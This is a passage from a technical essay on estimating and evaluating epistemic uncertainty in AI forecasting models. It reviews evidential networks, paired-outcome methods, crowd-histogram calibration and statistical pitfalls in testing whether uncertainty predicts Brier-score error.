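Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) checked whether evidential networks nevertheless produce sensible widths in practice (*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*). For comparison, they trained an ordinary network 100 times, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size, and recorded the distribution of its forecasts for each input, which they call the reference distribution. The task was artificial, with one input variable, a true probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and at most 1,000 training examples.

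With the averaged loss, the evidential networks' distributions shrank almost to points, and α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Penalizing departures from a flat distribution widened them, but they did not match the reference at any penalty weight the researchers tried. The mismatch was worst for inputs outside the range of the training data. Jürgens and colleagues also tested a loss that scores only the mean, as BBC's outcome penalty does. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting values, and the networks ended with very different values of α and β.

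Jürgens and colleagues prove that the penalty's weight fixes the total uncertainty across the training examples, and that training determines only how the network distributes that total. This may explain why evidential methods do well at tasks such as spotting unfamiliar images, where only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty matters.

The reference distribution is an imperfect standard. A network too simple for its task makes much the same error every time someone retrains it, so the reference can be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Results from repeated runs of a language model can also cluster tightly around a wrong value.

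### Two outcomes with the same probability

Two outcomes that share one probability do contain information about the width. Given p, two independent outcomes are both Yes with probability p². Averaging over the distribution gives

P(both Yes) = E[p²] = m² + v

If two events have the same unknown probability p and are otherwise independent, the probability that both occur is m² + v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the distribution over p. This probability is 0.40 for Beta(3, 2), about 0.365 for Beta(30, 20) and 0.36 if p is exactly 0.6. A researcher with many such pairs can estimate v by averaging (Y₁ − m)(Y₂ − m), where Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for events that occur and 0 for those that don't. With about 190 pairs, the standard error of that average is half the difference between the variances of the two Beta distributions.

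Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their network predicts one label for an input and then predicts a second, independent label given the first. The title comes from an analogy with students, since one who already knows the answer gains nothing by copying a neighbour's. For a Yes, the variance is

v = P(Yes) × [P(second Yes, given a first Yes) − P(Yes)]

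A first Yes has the same effect as drawing one more red ball from the urn. Under Beta(3, 2), it raises the probability of a second Yes by 6.67 percentage points, so v = 0.6 × 0.0667 = 0.04. Under Beta(30, 20), it raises that probability by only 0.8 points, and v is about 0.0047.

Johnson and colleagues proved that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, averaged over the inputs that the network treats alike. They tested this on photographs that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, using the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. In a harder version of the test, they added extra categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. For a perfect method, the two numbers in each pair of columns below would be equal.

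| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's predicted variance was the same in both versions, although its error almost tripled. Presumably its eight members made similar mistakes on the scrambled pictures, so their predictions still agreed.

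Pairs can also correct a variance estimate from another method. For a forecast f with a claimed variance v̂, the average of (Y₁ − f)(Y₂ − f) / v̂ over many pairs should be 1. If it is 3, the claimed variances are on average about three times too small. Johnson and colleagues use this ratio to build confidence intervals for the true probability without assuming anything about how that probability depends on the input. It is impossible to build useful intervals of this kind with only one outcome per input.

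### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. In its example, a model looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Perhaps every such scan is ambiguous, or perhaps half clearly show a need and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's verdict per scan, both situations produce half Yes and half No. With two independent verdicts per scan, the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

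A model is higher-order calibrated if its predicted distributions match the spread of true probabilities. For example, across all the cases where the model outputs Beta(3, 2), the true probabilities should follow Beta(3, 2). With k labels per case, researchers can recover the averages of the true probability p and its powers up to p^k. Two labels per case are enough to split the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because the split requires only the averages of p and p².

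Learning the distribution's full shape takes many more labels than learning its variance. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. This belief has mean 0.6 and variance 0.04, as does Beta(3, 2), so pairs of outcomes have the same probabilities under both. Even with three outcomes, the probabilities barely differ. All three are Yes 28.8% of the time under the two-point belief and 28.6% under Beta(3, 2). Ahdritz and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the recovered distribution that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

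### One-off events

Most forecasting questions resolve only once. OpenAI either filed for a listing before March 15 or did not, and nobody can repeat the event to observe a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for a patient's health outcome and argue that it is inherent in the task rather than a defect of their method.

Researchers might try to pair different questions, but this can mislead in two ways. If Polymarket and Kalshi both list the same event, their outcomes always agree because there is only one event. Counting them as a pair would give v = m(1−m), as if all the uncertainty were epistemic. Two companies' listings are separate events, but they have separate probabilities, p₁ and p₂. If both probabilities have mean m and the outcomes are otherwise independent, then

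P(both Yes) = m² + Cov(p₁, p₂)

These pairs reveal only the uncertainty that the two probabilities share, such as ignorance about how willing investors are to buy new shares that year, and not ignorance about a private vote by one company's board. A market crash that stopped both listings would also make the outcomes agree more often, and the formula would wrongly count that chance event as epistemic uncertainty.

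### A stronger model in place of the truth

Another approach is to replace the unknown probability with a better model's prediction, which is available even for an event that happens once. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried this for next-token prediction. Predicting the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" depends on knowing a fact, while many words could follow "Vänern is". When a small model was uncertain about a token and a much larger one was nearly sure, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. When both were uncertain, they counted it as approximately aleatoric.

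They then trained simple classifiers to predict the larger model's confidence from the small model's internal state alone. The classifiers reached an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen in training, and above 0.8 when trained on Wikipedia and tested on other material such as code. The researchers made the main task easier by leaving out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately more confident, but they also removed easy clues, such as the preceding token. So the small model's internal state apparently contains some information about which of its gaps a larger model could fill.

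In forecasting, a calibrator could learn its widths from a stronger forecaster. Suppose the calibrator cannot tell two questions apart, and the stronger forecaster gives 30% for one and 90% for the other. Training the calibrator to match both forecasts would produce a distribution with half its weight at each value and a variance of 0.09. This distribution is correct if the stronger forecaster's probabilities equal the true event probabilities.

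The method's obvious weakness is that the larger model has epistemic uncertainty too, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out for their own setting. If neither forecaster has information about the board's vote, both may give 60%, and the method would attribute all of the uncertainty to chance. For the best current systems, there is also no clearly better forecaster to use.

### What the spread of a crowd measures

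BBC puts the human crowd in the role of the stronger forecaster, but trains on the crowd's whole histogram instead of a single number. If the calibrator cannot distinguish among a group of questions, the penalty for mismatching their histograms is lowest when it outputs the average of those histograms. By the law of total variance, that average has a variance of

v = average variance within the crowds + variance between the crowds' means

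The second term is a reasonable measure of the calibrator's ignorance if the crowds' means are close to the event probabilities. It comes from observed probabilities rather than outcomes, which is the kind of data Bengs and colleagues say a second-order learner would need.

The first term is harder to justify. Dai and colleagues treat individual human forecasts as noisy samples from the true distribution over p, but disagreement can grow as ignorance shrinks. Suppose everyone knows that the share of red balls in an urn was drawn from Beta(3, 2), and the actual share is 60%. Each person privately draws some balls, replacing each one, and then reports a probability of red.

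| Private draws per person | Average variance of each person's own belief | Variance of the reported probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

With no private draws, everyone is as uncertain as possible and reports 60%, so the histogram is a single spike. With five draws each, everyone is better informed, but disagreement is at its highest. A narrow Metaculus histogram can therefore mean either that people know a lot or that they all rely on the same limited evidence.

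Polymarket's price histories have a different problem. They run until the market closes, so they include news that arrived after a forecaster would have had to answer. Suppose nobody could have predicted the court ruling that moved the price from 30% to 90% in the earlier example. For someone forecasting in the first week, the ruling was a matter of chance given everything public at the time, but training on the histogram treats the jump as epistemic uncertainty. The histogram's width also depends on how long the market stays open after the news, which has nothing to do with what anyone knew beforehand.

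Neither kind of histogram measures what the forecasting model doesn't know. A crowd that follows the news may agree on 95% even when a model whose training data ended months earlier has good reason to be unsure. Training on that crowd's histogram pulls the calibrator toward a narrow distribution near 95%. The calibrator learns to widen the distribution for missing news only if it also sees similar questions on which the crowd settled on other probabilities. A calibrator that memorised individual crowds' histograms during training could produce distributions that are too narrow on new questions. Dai and colleagues chose among training runs by the Brier score on the validation questions, which would not detect this problem because it depends only on the distribution's mean.

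### Sparse and corrupted crowds

Dai and colleagues also tested how much BBC depends on large, unbiased crowds. When they kept only 10% of the human forecasts on each training question, BBC had a Brier score of 0.129 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the input model, compared with 0.126 with the full crowds and 0.127 with outcomes alone. The sparse forecasts still seemed to help BBC rank events, as it put an event that happened above one that didn't in 73.8% of pairs, compared with 72.9% with outcomes alone and 74.4% with the full crowds. However, these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

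Distorting the forecasts had larger effects. The last column below shows how each distortion changes the standard deviation of a crowd's forecasts, ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%.

| Change to the training crowds | Brier score, Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard deviation of each crowd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | Unchanged |
| A quarter of forecasts replaced by random numbers | 0.131 | Usually much larger |
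| Half of forecasts replaced by random numbers | 0.144 | Usually much larger |
| Every forecast moved halfway toward 50% | 0.157 | Halved |
| Every forecast moved 1.5 times as far from 50% | 0.125 | 1.5 times as large |
| Every forecast lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | Unchanged |
| Every forecast raised by 10 points | 0.137 | Unchanged |

Two of the distortions did no harm. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, most of which resolved No, so lower or more extreme forecasts tended to be more accurate. They say random numbers and moving forecasts toward 50% did damage because both flatten the predicted distributions. This explanation fits the random numbers, since replacing a quarter of the forecasts with them in a crowd centred on 10% raises the standard deviation from 5 points to about 23. But moving every forecast halfway toward 50% narrows the crowd's histogram, so that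 damage more likely comes from the shift in the mean.

The Brier scores in these tests depend only on the mean of BBC's distribution. Lowering every forecast by 10 points leaves the crowds' variance unchanged, while moving every forecast away from 50% more than doubles it, yet both gave a score of 0.125. A calibrator could therefore pass all of these tests with variances that are far too large or too small.

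## How to test whether uncertainty predicts error

To judge a variance, researchers have to compare it with the forecasts' errors. They usually check whether forecasts with higher measured uncertainty have worse Brier scores. Anyone with a set of resolved questions can run this check, but a measure can pass it without containing any information about what the forecaster doesn't know.

### The usual test

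Each resolved question has a forecast, an outcome and a measure of uncertainty, such as sampling variance. The researcher sorts the questions from least to most uncertain, averages the Brier score over neighbouring questions, and plots the average against the rank. A rising curve means the measure predicts the score.

Dai and colleagues ran this test with a moving window of 300 questions. They compared BBC's variance with the variance of repeated runs and with the confidence a model states after answering. Smoothing makes the resulting curve look more precise than it is, because only five windows fit into their 1,614 test questions without overlapping. The curve therefore contains roughly five independent averages.

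Even when averaged over 300 questions, a Brier score is noisy. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated sets of 300 events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that matched those probabilities exactly had a median score of 0.167, and 95% of the sets scored between 0.144 and 0.190. When the forecasts missed by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, the median was 0.179 and the 95% range was 0.156 to 0.203, which mostly overlaps with the range for the exact forecasts.

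### Chance and excess error

For a forecast f and an event probability p*, the difference between forecast and outcome is (f − p*) + (p* − Y). To get the expected Brier score, square this sum and average over the outcome. The cross term, 2(f − p*)(p* − Y), averages zero because Y averages p*, and (p* − Y)² averages p*(1 − p*). Therefore

E[(f − Y)²] = p*(1 − p*) + (f − p*)²

The chance term, p*(1 − p*), is the expected score of a forecaster who knows p*. The excess error, (f − p*)², is the only part that better forecasting could remove, and it is often much smaller than the chance term. Hoessly points out that missing p* by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while raising p* from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 even for a perfect forecaster.

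The chance term can therefore account for the entire slope in the usual test. Suppose a forecaster always gives the exact event probability. Forecasts of 95% score 0.0475 on average, and forecasts of 60% score 0.24. The excess error is zero on every question, yet any measure that tends to be larger near 50% will seem to predict error.

Sampling variance is one such measure. Suppose a model's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds on every question. In probabilities, the standard deviation is about 0.2 × m(1 − m), where m is the mean forecast, which gives 4.8 percentage points at 60% and 1 point at 95%. Ranking forecasts from lowest to highest sampling variance would put the 60% forecasts last and produce a steep slope, although the scatter contains no information about any particular question.

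Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied forecasts of asset returns by seven AI "advisors", all built on Gemini models. The error of their average forecast rose from about 10 percentage points where they disagreed least to 21 where they disagreed most. The error of predicting no price change rose by almost the same amount, because the advisors disagreed most about volatile assets.

### Why a perfect estimate does not predict the score

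The usual test can also fail a measure that is exactly right. Suppose a forecaster's second-order distributions are correct, so that among all questions with mean m and variance v, the event probabilities really do have that mean and variance. The forecaster reports m. By the law of total variance, the chance term averages m(1 − m) − v. The excess error, (m − p*)², averages v. Adding them gives

E[(m − Y)²] = [m(1 − m) − v] + v = m(1 − m)

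The variance cancels out of the expected score, so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both give 0.24, even though the average excess error is more than eight times as large under Beta(3, 2).

For a given m, the whole distribution of scores is the same for every v, not just the average. The score is (1 − m)² if the event happens, which has probability m, and m² if it doesn't, and none of these quantities depends on v. So once m is known, even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty doesn't help predict the raw score. It does predict excess error, but that depends on p*, which can't be observed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) calls finding a model that gives every event's individual probability a "typically unattainable goal".

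If v does predict the score among forecasts with the same m, those forecasts are miscalibrated. Let r be the share of events that happen among questions with forecast m and variance v. Their expected score is

r(1 − m)² + (1 − r)m² = m(1 − m) + (r − m)(1 − 2m)

so v can affect the score only through r. Suppose a model gives 10% to 300 events. Of the 200 with low variance, 5% happen, and of the 100 with high variance, 20% happen. Thirty events happen in all, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but the average score is 0.05 at low variance and 0.17 at high variance.

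Replacing the 10% forecasts with 5% and 20% improves the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.085. *Calibeating* (2022) describes the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score, which measures the gap between forecasts and frequencies, and a refinement score, which is the variance of outcomes within groups. If we group the 300 questions only by forecast, the calibration score is 0. If we also group them by the variance v, it is 0.005, which is the amount the correction removes. After the correction, v adds nothing to the new forecasts as a predictor of the score. The slope also does not show whether v was the right size.

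When the forecast is exactly 50%, the factor (1 − 2m) is zero and the raw score is always 0.25, so it provides no information about v, even if the forecasts are badly miscalibrated.

### How a Beta distribution ties variance to the forecast

A Beta distribution with mean m has variance v = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1). If a calibrator gave every question the same α + β, ranking questions by v would be the same as ranking them by how close the forecast is to 50%.

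Requiring both parameters to exceed 1, as BBC does for each of its components, strengthens the link. For a mean of 50% or less, α = m(α + β) must exceed 1, so α + β must exceed 1/m. Substituting this into the formula for the variance gives

v < m²(1 − m) / (1 + m)

For a mean above 50%, replace m with 1 − m.

| Mean forecast | Expected score if calibrated, m(1 − m) | Ceiling on v for a single Beta |
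|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.24 | 0.069 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.0082 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0023 |

The maximum variance falls by a factor of 37 as the mean forecast goes from 50% to 5%. A calibrator of this kind would pass the usual test almost automatically if its mean forecasts were calibrated.

The variance of a mixture of Betas depends less on its mean than the variance of a single Beta does. For example, a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on Beta(2, 98) and 0.1 on Beta(8, 17) has a mean of 5% and a variance of 0.0091, four times the ceiling for a single Beta. BBC uses a mixture of five components, so its variance is partly independent of its mean, though the variance still can't exceed m(1 − m). Dai and colleagues did not hold the forecast fixed in their plot, so its slope doesn't show how much BBC's variance helps predict error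 beyond what its mean already predicts.

### Better tests

The five tests below either hold m fixed or get closer to measuring excess error.

| Test | Result if v is exactly right | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores within bands of m | High v and low v score the same | m hardly varies within a band |
| Regress the score on m(1 − m) and v | Coefficients of 1 and 0 | The curve for m has the right shape |
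| Subtract a reference forecast's score | The difference rises one for one with v | The reference uses the same information and is equally accurate at every v |
| Simulate events with known probabilities | Excess error averages v | Simulated ignorance resembles real ignorance |
| Add evidence | High-v forecasts move more | The evidence is equally relevant at every v |

### Holding the forecast fixed

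To compare within bands, a researcher groups questions with similar forecasts, splits each group at its median variance and compares the average scores of the two halves. If a band is too wide, the halves can still differ in m. For example, in a band from 5% to 15%, the low-variance half might have forecasts of about 8% and the high-variance half about 12%. Even if all the forecasts are calibrated, the average scores will differ by about 0.032. Subtracting m(1 − m) from each score removes this gap. The result is (Y − m)(1 − 2m), which averages zero in any group of calibrated forecasts.

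If v is correct, this test finds no difference, so finding none isn't evidence against v. A difference shows that v detects miscalibration. Scores hardly vary for forecasts near 50%, so it is better to compare how often the events happened.

A regression uses all the questions at once:

score = a + b × m(1 − m) + c × v

If forecasts are calibrated at every level of v, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. But overconfidence makes the relationship between the score and m(1 − m) nonlinear. For example, if events given 5% happen 15% of the time, those forecasts score 0.1375 on average instead of 0.0475. Since v also varies with m, the estimate of c may partly reflect this nonlinearity. Researchers can avoid this by first recalibrating the forecasts using other questions, or by fitting a separate constant for each band of m.

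The standard errors must also allow for unequal noise, because the standard deviation of the score for calibrated forecasts is 0.24 at 10% and zero at 50%. If v follows m closely, the estimate of c will be imprecise, and an interval that includes zero won't rule out an effect. Ramdowar gives the same warning about a regression that controlled for past volatility.

### Subtracting a reference forecast's score

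Suppose there is a second forecast, g, for the same question, such as a market price. Both forecasts face the same outcome, so the chance term cancels:

E[(f − Y)² − (g − Y)²] = (f − p*)² − (g − p*)²

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, proved that over many questions the average observed difference converges to the average of the right-hand side, even though nobody observes p*. The standard error of the average observed difference is at most the root-mean-square gap between f and g divided by the square root of the number of questions. With a gap of 10 points and 1,000 questions, that is about 0.003. They applied the method to rain forecasts for Queens, New York, and found that those made two days ahead scored 0.021 worse than those made one day ahead, with a margin of error of 0.010.

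If the reference were exactly p*, the difference would measure excess error and would average v for a correct estimate. A less accurate reference lowers the difference by its own excess error. This doesn't change the slope if the reference is equally accurate at every level of v. But a crowd probably does worse on questions that are also hard for models, which makes the slope too shallow. Like disagreement between models, the test misses shared mistakes.

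If the reference forecaster is crude, the difference in scores still depends heavily on p*, which the subtraction was meant to prevent. For example, a reference forecaster who answers 17% to every question has no excess error when p* is 17%, but an excess error of 0.185 when p* is 60%.

The leaderboard of ForecastBench, the benchmark used in the comparison with superforecasters, has applied this kind of adjustment. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question, then adds back a constant. In that study's experiments, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and differences between twelve forecasting methods for less than 3%, so comparing forecasts on the same question removes much irrelevant variation. However, the adjustment is of little use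 for a forecaster that was shown the price and stayed close to it, because the two Brier scores will be nearly equal whatever v is.

The date of the reference matters too. Suppose g is a market price from after the model made its forecast, and news has since moved the probability from p* to q. If the market is accurate, the expected difference becomes

(f − p*)² + Var(q)

If the market price comes from after the forecast date, news that nobody could have known on that date counts as the model's error. A price taken once the answer is known equals the outcome, so the measured difference is the raw Brier score, including all of the chance term. The averages of BBC's Polymarket histograms have part of this fault because they include prices up to the market's close. A price from before the forecast date has the opposite fault, since it lacks news that the model may have seen.

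Lai and colleagues also describe a method that needs no reference, for events that share the same probability, such as defaults among borrowers whom a bank has placed in one risk class. If 30 of 100 borrowers in a class default, the variance of the outcomes is 0.212. A forecast of 40% for each borrower scores 0.22, so the estimated excess error is the difference, about 0.008. Forecasting questions rarely come in such classes. If the events in a group have different probabilities, the method treats those differences as chance and underestimates the excess error.

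### Events with known probabilities

A researcher who builds the events knows p* and can calculate (f − p*)² directly. Suppose the prompt tells a model that an urn's share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that two of three draws with replacement were red. The correct belief about the share is Beta(3, 2), which gives a forecast of 60% for red on the next draw. If 29 of 48 draws were red, the correct belief is Beta(30, 20), which gives the same forecast but has a much smaller variance.

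Sampling variance would fail this test, because a model that does the arithmetic correctly will answer 60% every time for both urns.

Simulated events may not resemble real ones. An urn puzzle states every relevant fact, but a model forecasting a merger may be unable to identify which facts are missing. To make the test more realistic, a researcher could simulate a company, generate news articles about it, and withhold some of them from the model. The result would still depend on the researcher's rules for generating the events.

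### Adding evidence

If v measures what a forecaster doesn't know, forecasts with high v should change more when the forecaster learns something. To test this, the researcher records a forecast f₀, supplies new articles or allows a search, and records a second forecast f₁. The researcher then compares the squared change, (f₁ − f₀)², with v. This test doesn't require outcomes, so it works on questions that are still open.

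Run-to-run noise can move the mean forecast even if the evidence changes nothing. With K runs before the evidence and K after, noise adds on average s₀²/K + s₁²/K to the squared movement of the means, where s₀² and s₁² are the sample variances. Unless the researcher subtracts this amount, sampling variance will predict movement because both contain the same noise. Forecasts should also be compared within bands of m, because a consistent reasoner's expected squared movement can't exceed m(1 − m).

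Movement may also come from overreaction. For a consistent reasoner, the average squared movement equals the average improvement in the Brier score, so researchers can compare the two once the questions resolve. They can also check the total movement over many steps. For a consistent reasoner starting at 50%, the squares of the moves add up to at most 0.25 on average, however many steps there are. In the WorldAtlas run from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (50%, 5%, 65%, 28%), they add up to 0.70. A single run can exceed 0.25 by luck, but if most runs looked like this one, the movement would reflect instability more than learning.

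Finally, a forecast may stay the same because the evidence was irrelevant. A search that finds nothing about a board's private vote won't change the forecast much, even if v is rightly high.

### Retention curves

A retention curve shows the average score of the forecasts that remain after a researcher discards the most uncertain ones, for example when keeping 75%, 50% or 25%. It has the same problem as the usual test, since the average improves even if v only measures how close a forecast is to 50%. Counting forecasts as right or wrong by which side of 50% they fall on doesn't fix this, because calibrated forecasts of 60% are wrong 40% of the time and calibrated forecasts of 95% only 5% of the time.

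The natural comparison is a second curve that ranks forecasts by m(1 − m). If forecasts are calibrated at every level of v, no other ranking based on m and v can give a lower expected raw score, so a lower curve for v is a sign of miscalibration. To test whether v identifies forecasts with little excess error, the researcher can instead plot the difference in score from a reference forecast.

Ramdowar drew both kinds of curve. Keeping the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement cut the average error by about a third, and keeping the quarter with the least volatile assets cut it by almost half. But on those assets the advisors were no more accurate than a prediction of no change. Selecting forecasts by disagreement divided by volatility gave a larger error than keeping the full set.

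### Sample size and related questions

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the test. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference in excess error between questions with a Beta(3, 2) belief and questions with a Beta(30, 20) belief. If the event probabilities are known, about 15 questions of each kind are enough. If the researcher has only outcomes and a reference forecast that happens to equal p*, about 200 of each are needed. With raw scores, no number is enough, because both kinds of question have the same expected score.

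When questions are related, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, 121 of them about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. If the scores on those 121 questions had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, they would give about as much information as nine independent questions.

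To account for this, researchers can draw whole clusters of related questions at random with replacement, recalculate the slope, and repeat this several thousand times. Repeated runs of the same question, and versions of it with different deadlines, belong in the same cluster. The middle 95% of the slopes gives a confidence interval. Researchers should also redo the ranking and banding in each resample, because those steps depend on the data.

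The choice of cluster can change the conclusion. Ramdowar compared keeping the least volatile assets with keeping those the advisors disagreed about least. Resampling individual assets gave an interval from −4.3 to −0.8 percentage points for the difference in error, but resampling 16 larger groups of related assets widened it to between −5.7 and almost zero.

Wrongly recorded outcomes distort the scores of confident forecasts most. An expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions in the study by Bosse and colleagues and found that two had Yes and No reversed and two more should have been annulled. If 2% of outcomes are reversed, calibrated forecasts of 5% score about 0.064 instead of 0.0475, while the score for forecasts of 60% hardly changes. The errors therefore flatten the slope in the usual test.

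### Leaked outcomes

Leakage can make uncertainty appear to predict error when it doesn't. If a model has memorized an event's outcome or finds it in a search, all its runs will agree and its score will be close to zero. If this happens on a fifth of the questions, the least uncertain fifth will have almost perfect scores, even if variance is unrelated to error on the rest. Subtracting a market price doesn't help, because the model will score far better than the market on the leaked questions.

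Using questions that opened after the model's training ended reduces the risk that it remembers the answers, but web searches can still reveal them. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the search engine excluded pages dated after the forecast, a second model screened the rest, the data tools cut off later values, and the system blocked pages that might show the resolution. A different model then audited the search results that the forecaster saw and flagged only 1.5% of them, but the flagged results came from 14 (18%) of the 76 questions that used web search. A researcher can repeat the test without those questions to see whether the slope persists.

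Outcomes can also leak through the analysis. A rule that predicts error from v, or a correction for miscalibration, should be fitted only to questions that had resolved before the test forecasts were made. That can leave very little data. When the last of Ramdowar's four batches of forecasts came out, only one outcome from the earlier three batches was known.

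## What the tests have found

### Three measures on the same questions

Dai and colleagues plotted the Brier score on their test questions against three measures of uncertainty: stated confidence, sampling variance and BBC's variance. For stated confidence, they asked a model for a forecast and then for its confidence in that forecast on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the answer from 1 to get a measure of uncertainty. They calculated sampling variance from runs at a temperature of 1.

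Stated confidence had no consistent relation to the score, and its curve was noisy. The score rose with sampling variance, but the curve flattened among the most uncertain questions. The score rose steadily with BBC's variance for all seven input models, and the curves resembled the one for human forecasts. Dai and colleagues call BBC's variance a strong predictor of error based on the shape of these curves, but they report no correlation coefficient, slope or confidence interval.

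The shapes of these curves are uncertain. About 17% of the test events happened. If every forecast were 17%, the average score over a window of 300 questions would have a standard error of about 0.014, and the averages of two separate windows would differ by more than 0.04 by chance in one comparison in twenty. Each curve has only about five independent averages, so the flattening of the sampling variance curve may depend on one or two of them.

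Sampling variance was also at a disadvantage because it was estimated from few runs, three for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for the other models. Suppose a model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on one question and 10 on another. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the sampling variance will be higher for the second question 80% of the time with three runs per question, and about 97% of the time with ten. BBC's variance doesn't have this noise because the trained calibrator always gives the same variance for the same input.

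Sampling variance is necessarily related to the error of a single forecast, because the random part of a run is also part of its error. Averaging the runs lowered Claude's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.143 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.158 to 0.143. If the plotted scores are for single forecasts, some of the error that sampling variance predicted was noise that averaging would have removed.

BBC's steady slope may come largely from the mean forecast m, which the plot does not hold fixed. With Claude as the input model, BBC was well calibrated, so its expected Brier score was probably close to m(1 − m). Any measure that rises as m approaches 50% would then produce a steady slope. Dai and colleagues did not plot m(1 − m) for comparison.

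Stated confidence may follow the forecast less closely than BBC does, which would hurt its result on the usual test. A model can be right to be very confident that a coin is fair, yet its forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A model that can't tell whether an event has a 1% or a 5% chance is right to report low confidence, yet its score will usually be close to zero. The test would count both answers against stated confidence. Stated confidence may still be a poor measure, but this difference may partly explain why it did badly and BBC did well.

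*TimeSeek* (2026) compares forecasting agents with prediction-market prices, and its results illustrate how raw error can mislead on real questions. The agents did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when the market was nearly certain. If the market is calibrated, raw Brier scores are highest near 50%, where the agents were most competitive. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, since an excess error of 0.01 is 4% of a calibrated market's expected score at 50% but 21% of it at 5%. A measure that only tracked closeness to 50% could pass the usual test while drawing attention away from the questions where the agents lagged furthest behind the market.

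### Asking a model how sure it is

Other studies have also found stated confidence uninformative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested seven models from different developers on the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 company earnings calls. Each model scored the calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk, and reported its confidence in each score. About 30% of the confidence reports were exactly 0.80, which leaves little variation for ranking the scores by confidence.

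Two models agreed less when both were confident, although they should have agreed more if confidence identified dependable scores. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 over all calls, 0.48 when both models were at or above their own median confidence, and 0.33 under the strictest definition of high confidence. Selection could explain some of this drop, because correlations shrink when the selected calls are more alike. But a model's confidence also barely predicted how far its score would be from the other models' consensus.

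A model can instead state a whole distribution. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for a distribution for each of 178 statistics that they had calculated from data on American health, company finance and salaries. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. They combined the conditions at random, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. The models chose a normal, log-normal or Beta distribution and supplied its parameters.

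This design largely avoids the problem of chance. Each statistic is a fixed number that the researchers know fairly precisely, so nearly all of a model's error comes from gaps in its knowledge. Even so, Renda and colleagues found only a weak relation between stated uncertainty and accuracy. Wider distributions went with larger errors on the health statistics, but not reliably on the other two datasets.

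The better result for health may be due to differences in scale. The health data covered fourteen basic quantities, while the salary data covered only one. If the researchers ranked standard deviations and errors in their original units, quantities that run into the hundreds would tend to have both wider distributions and larger errors than quantities below 1. A model could then appear to estimate its own uncertainty well merely because its standard deviations reflected the units.

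The widths were also often wrong. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. For company finance, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values, which suggests that their distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been. Their salary distributions were too wide. Renda and colleagues found that changing the temperature or reasoning effort, the system prompt, or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

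### Agreement among investment advisers

Ramdowar used a reference forecast to check whether agreement identifies good forecasts or easy cases. The data come from iPulse AI, an investment research platform on which versions of Gemini with different prompts predict asset returns. One prompt focuses on accounting risks, and another on the effects of debt and economic cycles. Ramdowar grouped ten versions into seven frameworks and used the average prediction as the forecast and the standard deviation as the measure of disagreement.

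The study covers 928 outcomes from four batches of forecasts issued between April and July 2026. Each batch covered 232 assets, most of them company shares, and each forecast was for an asset's percentage return over about three months. Ramdowar sorted the assets in each batch by disagreement and compared the average prediction with a forecast of no price change. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

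| Disagreement | Error of the average prediction | Error of the no-change forecast | Difference | Past volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
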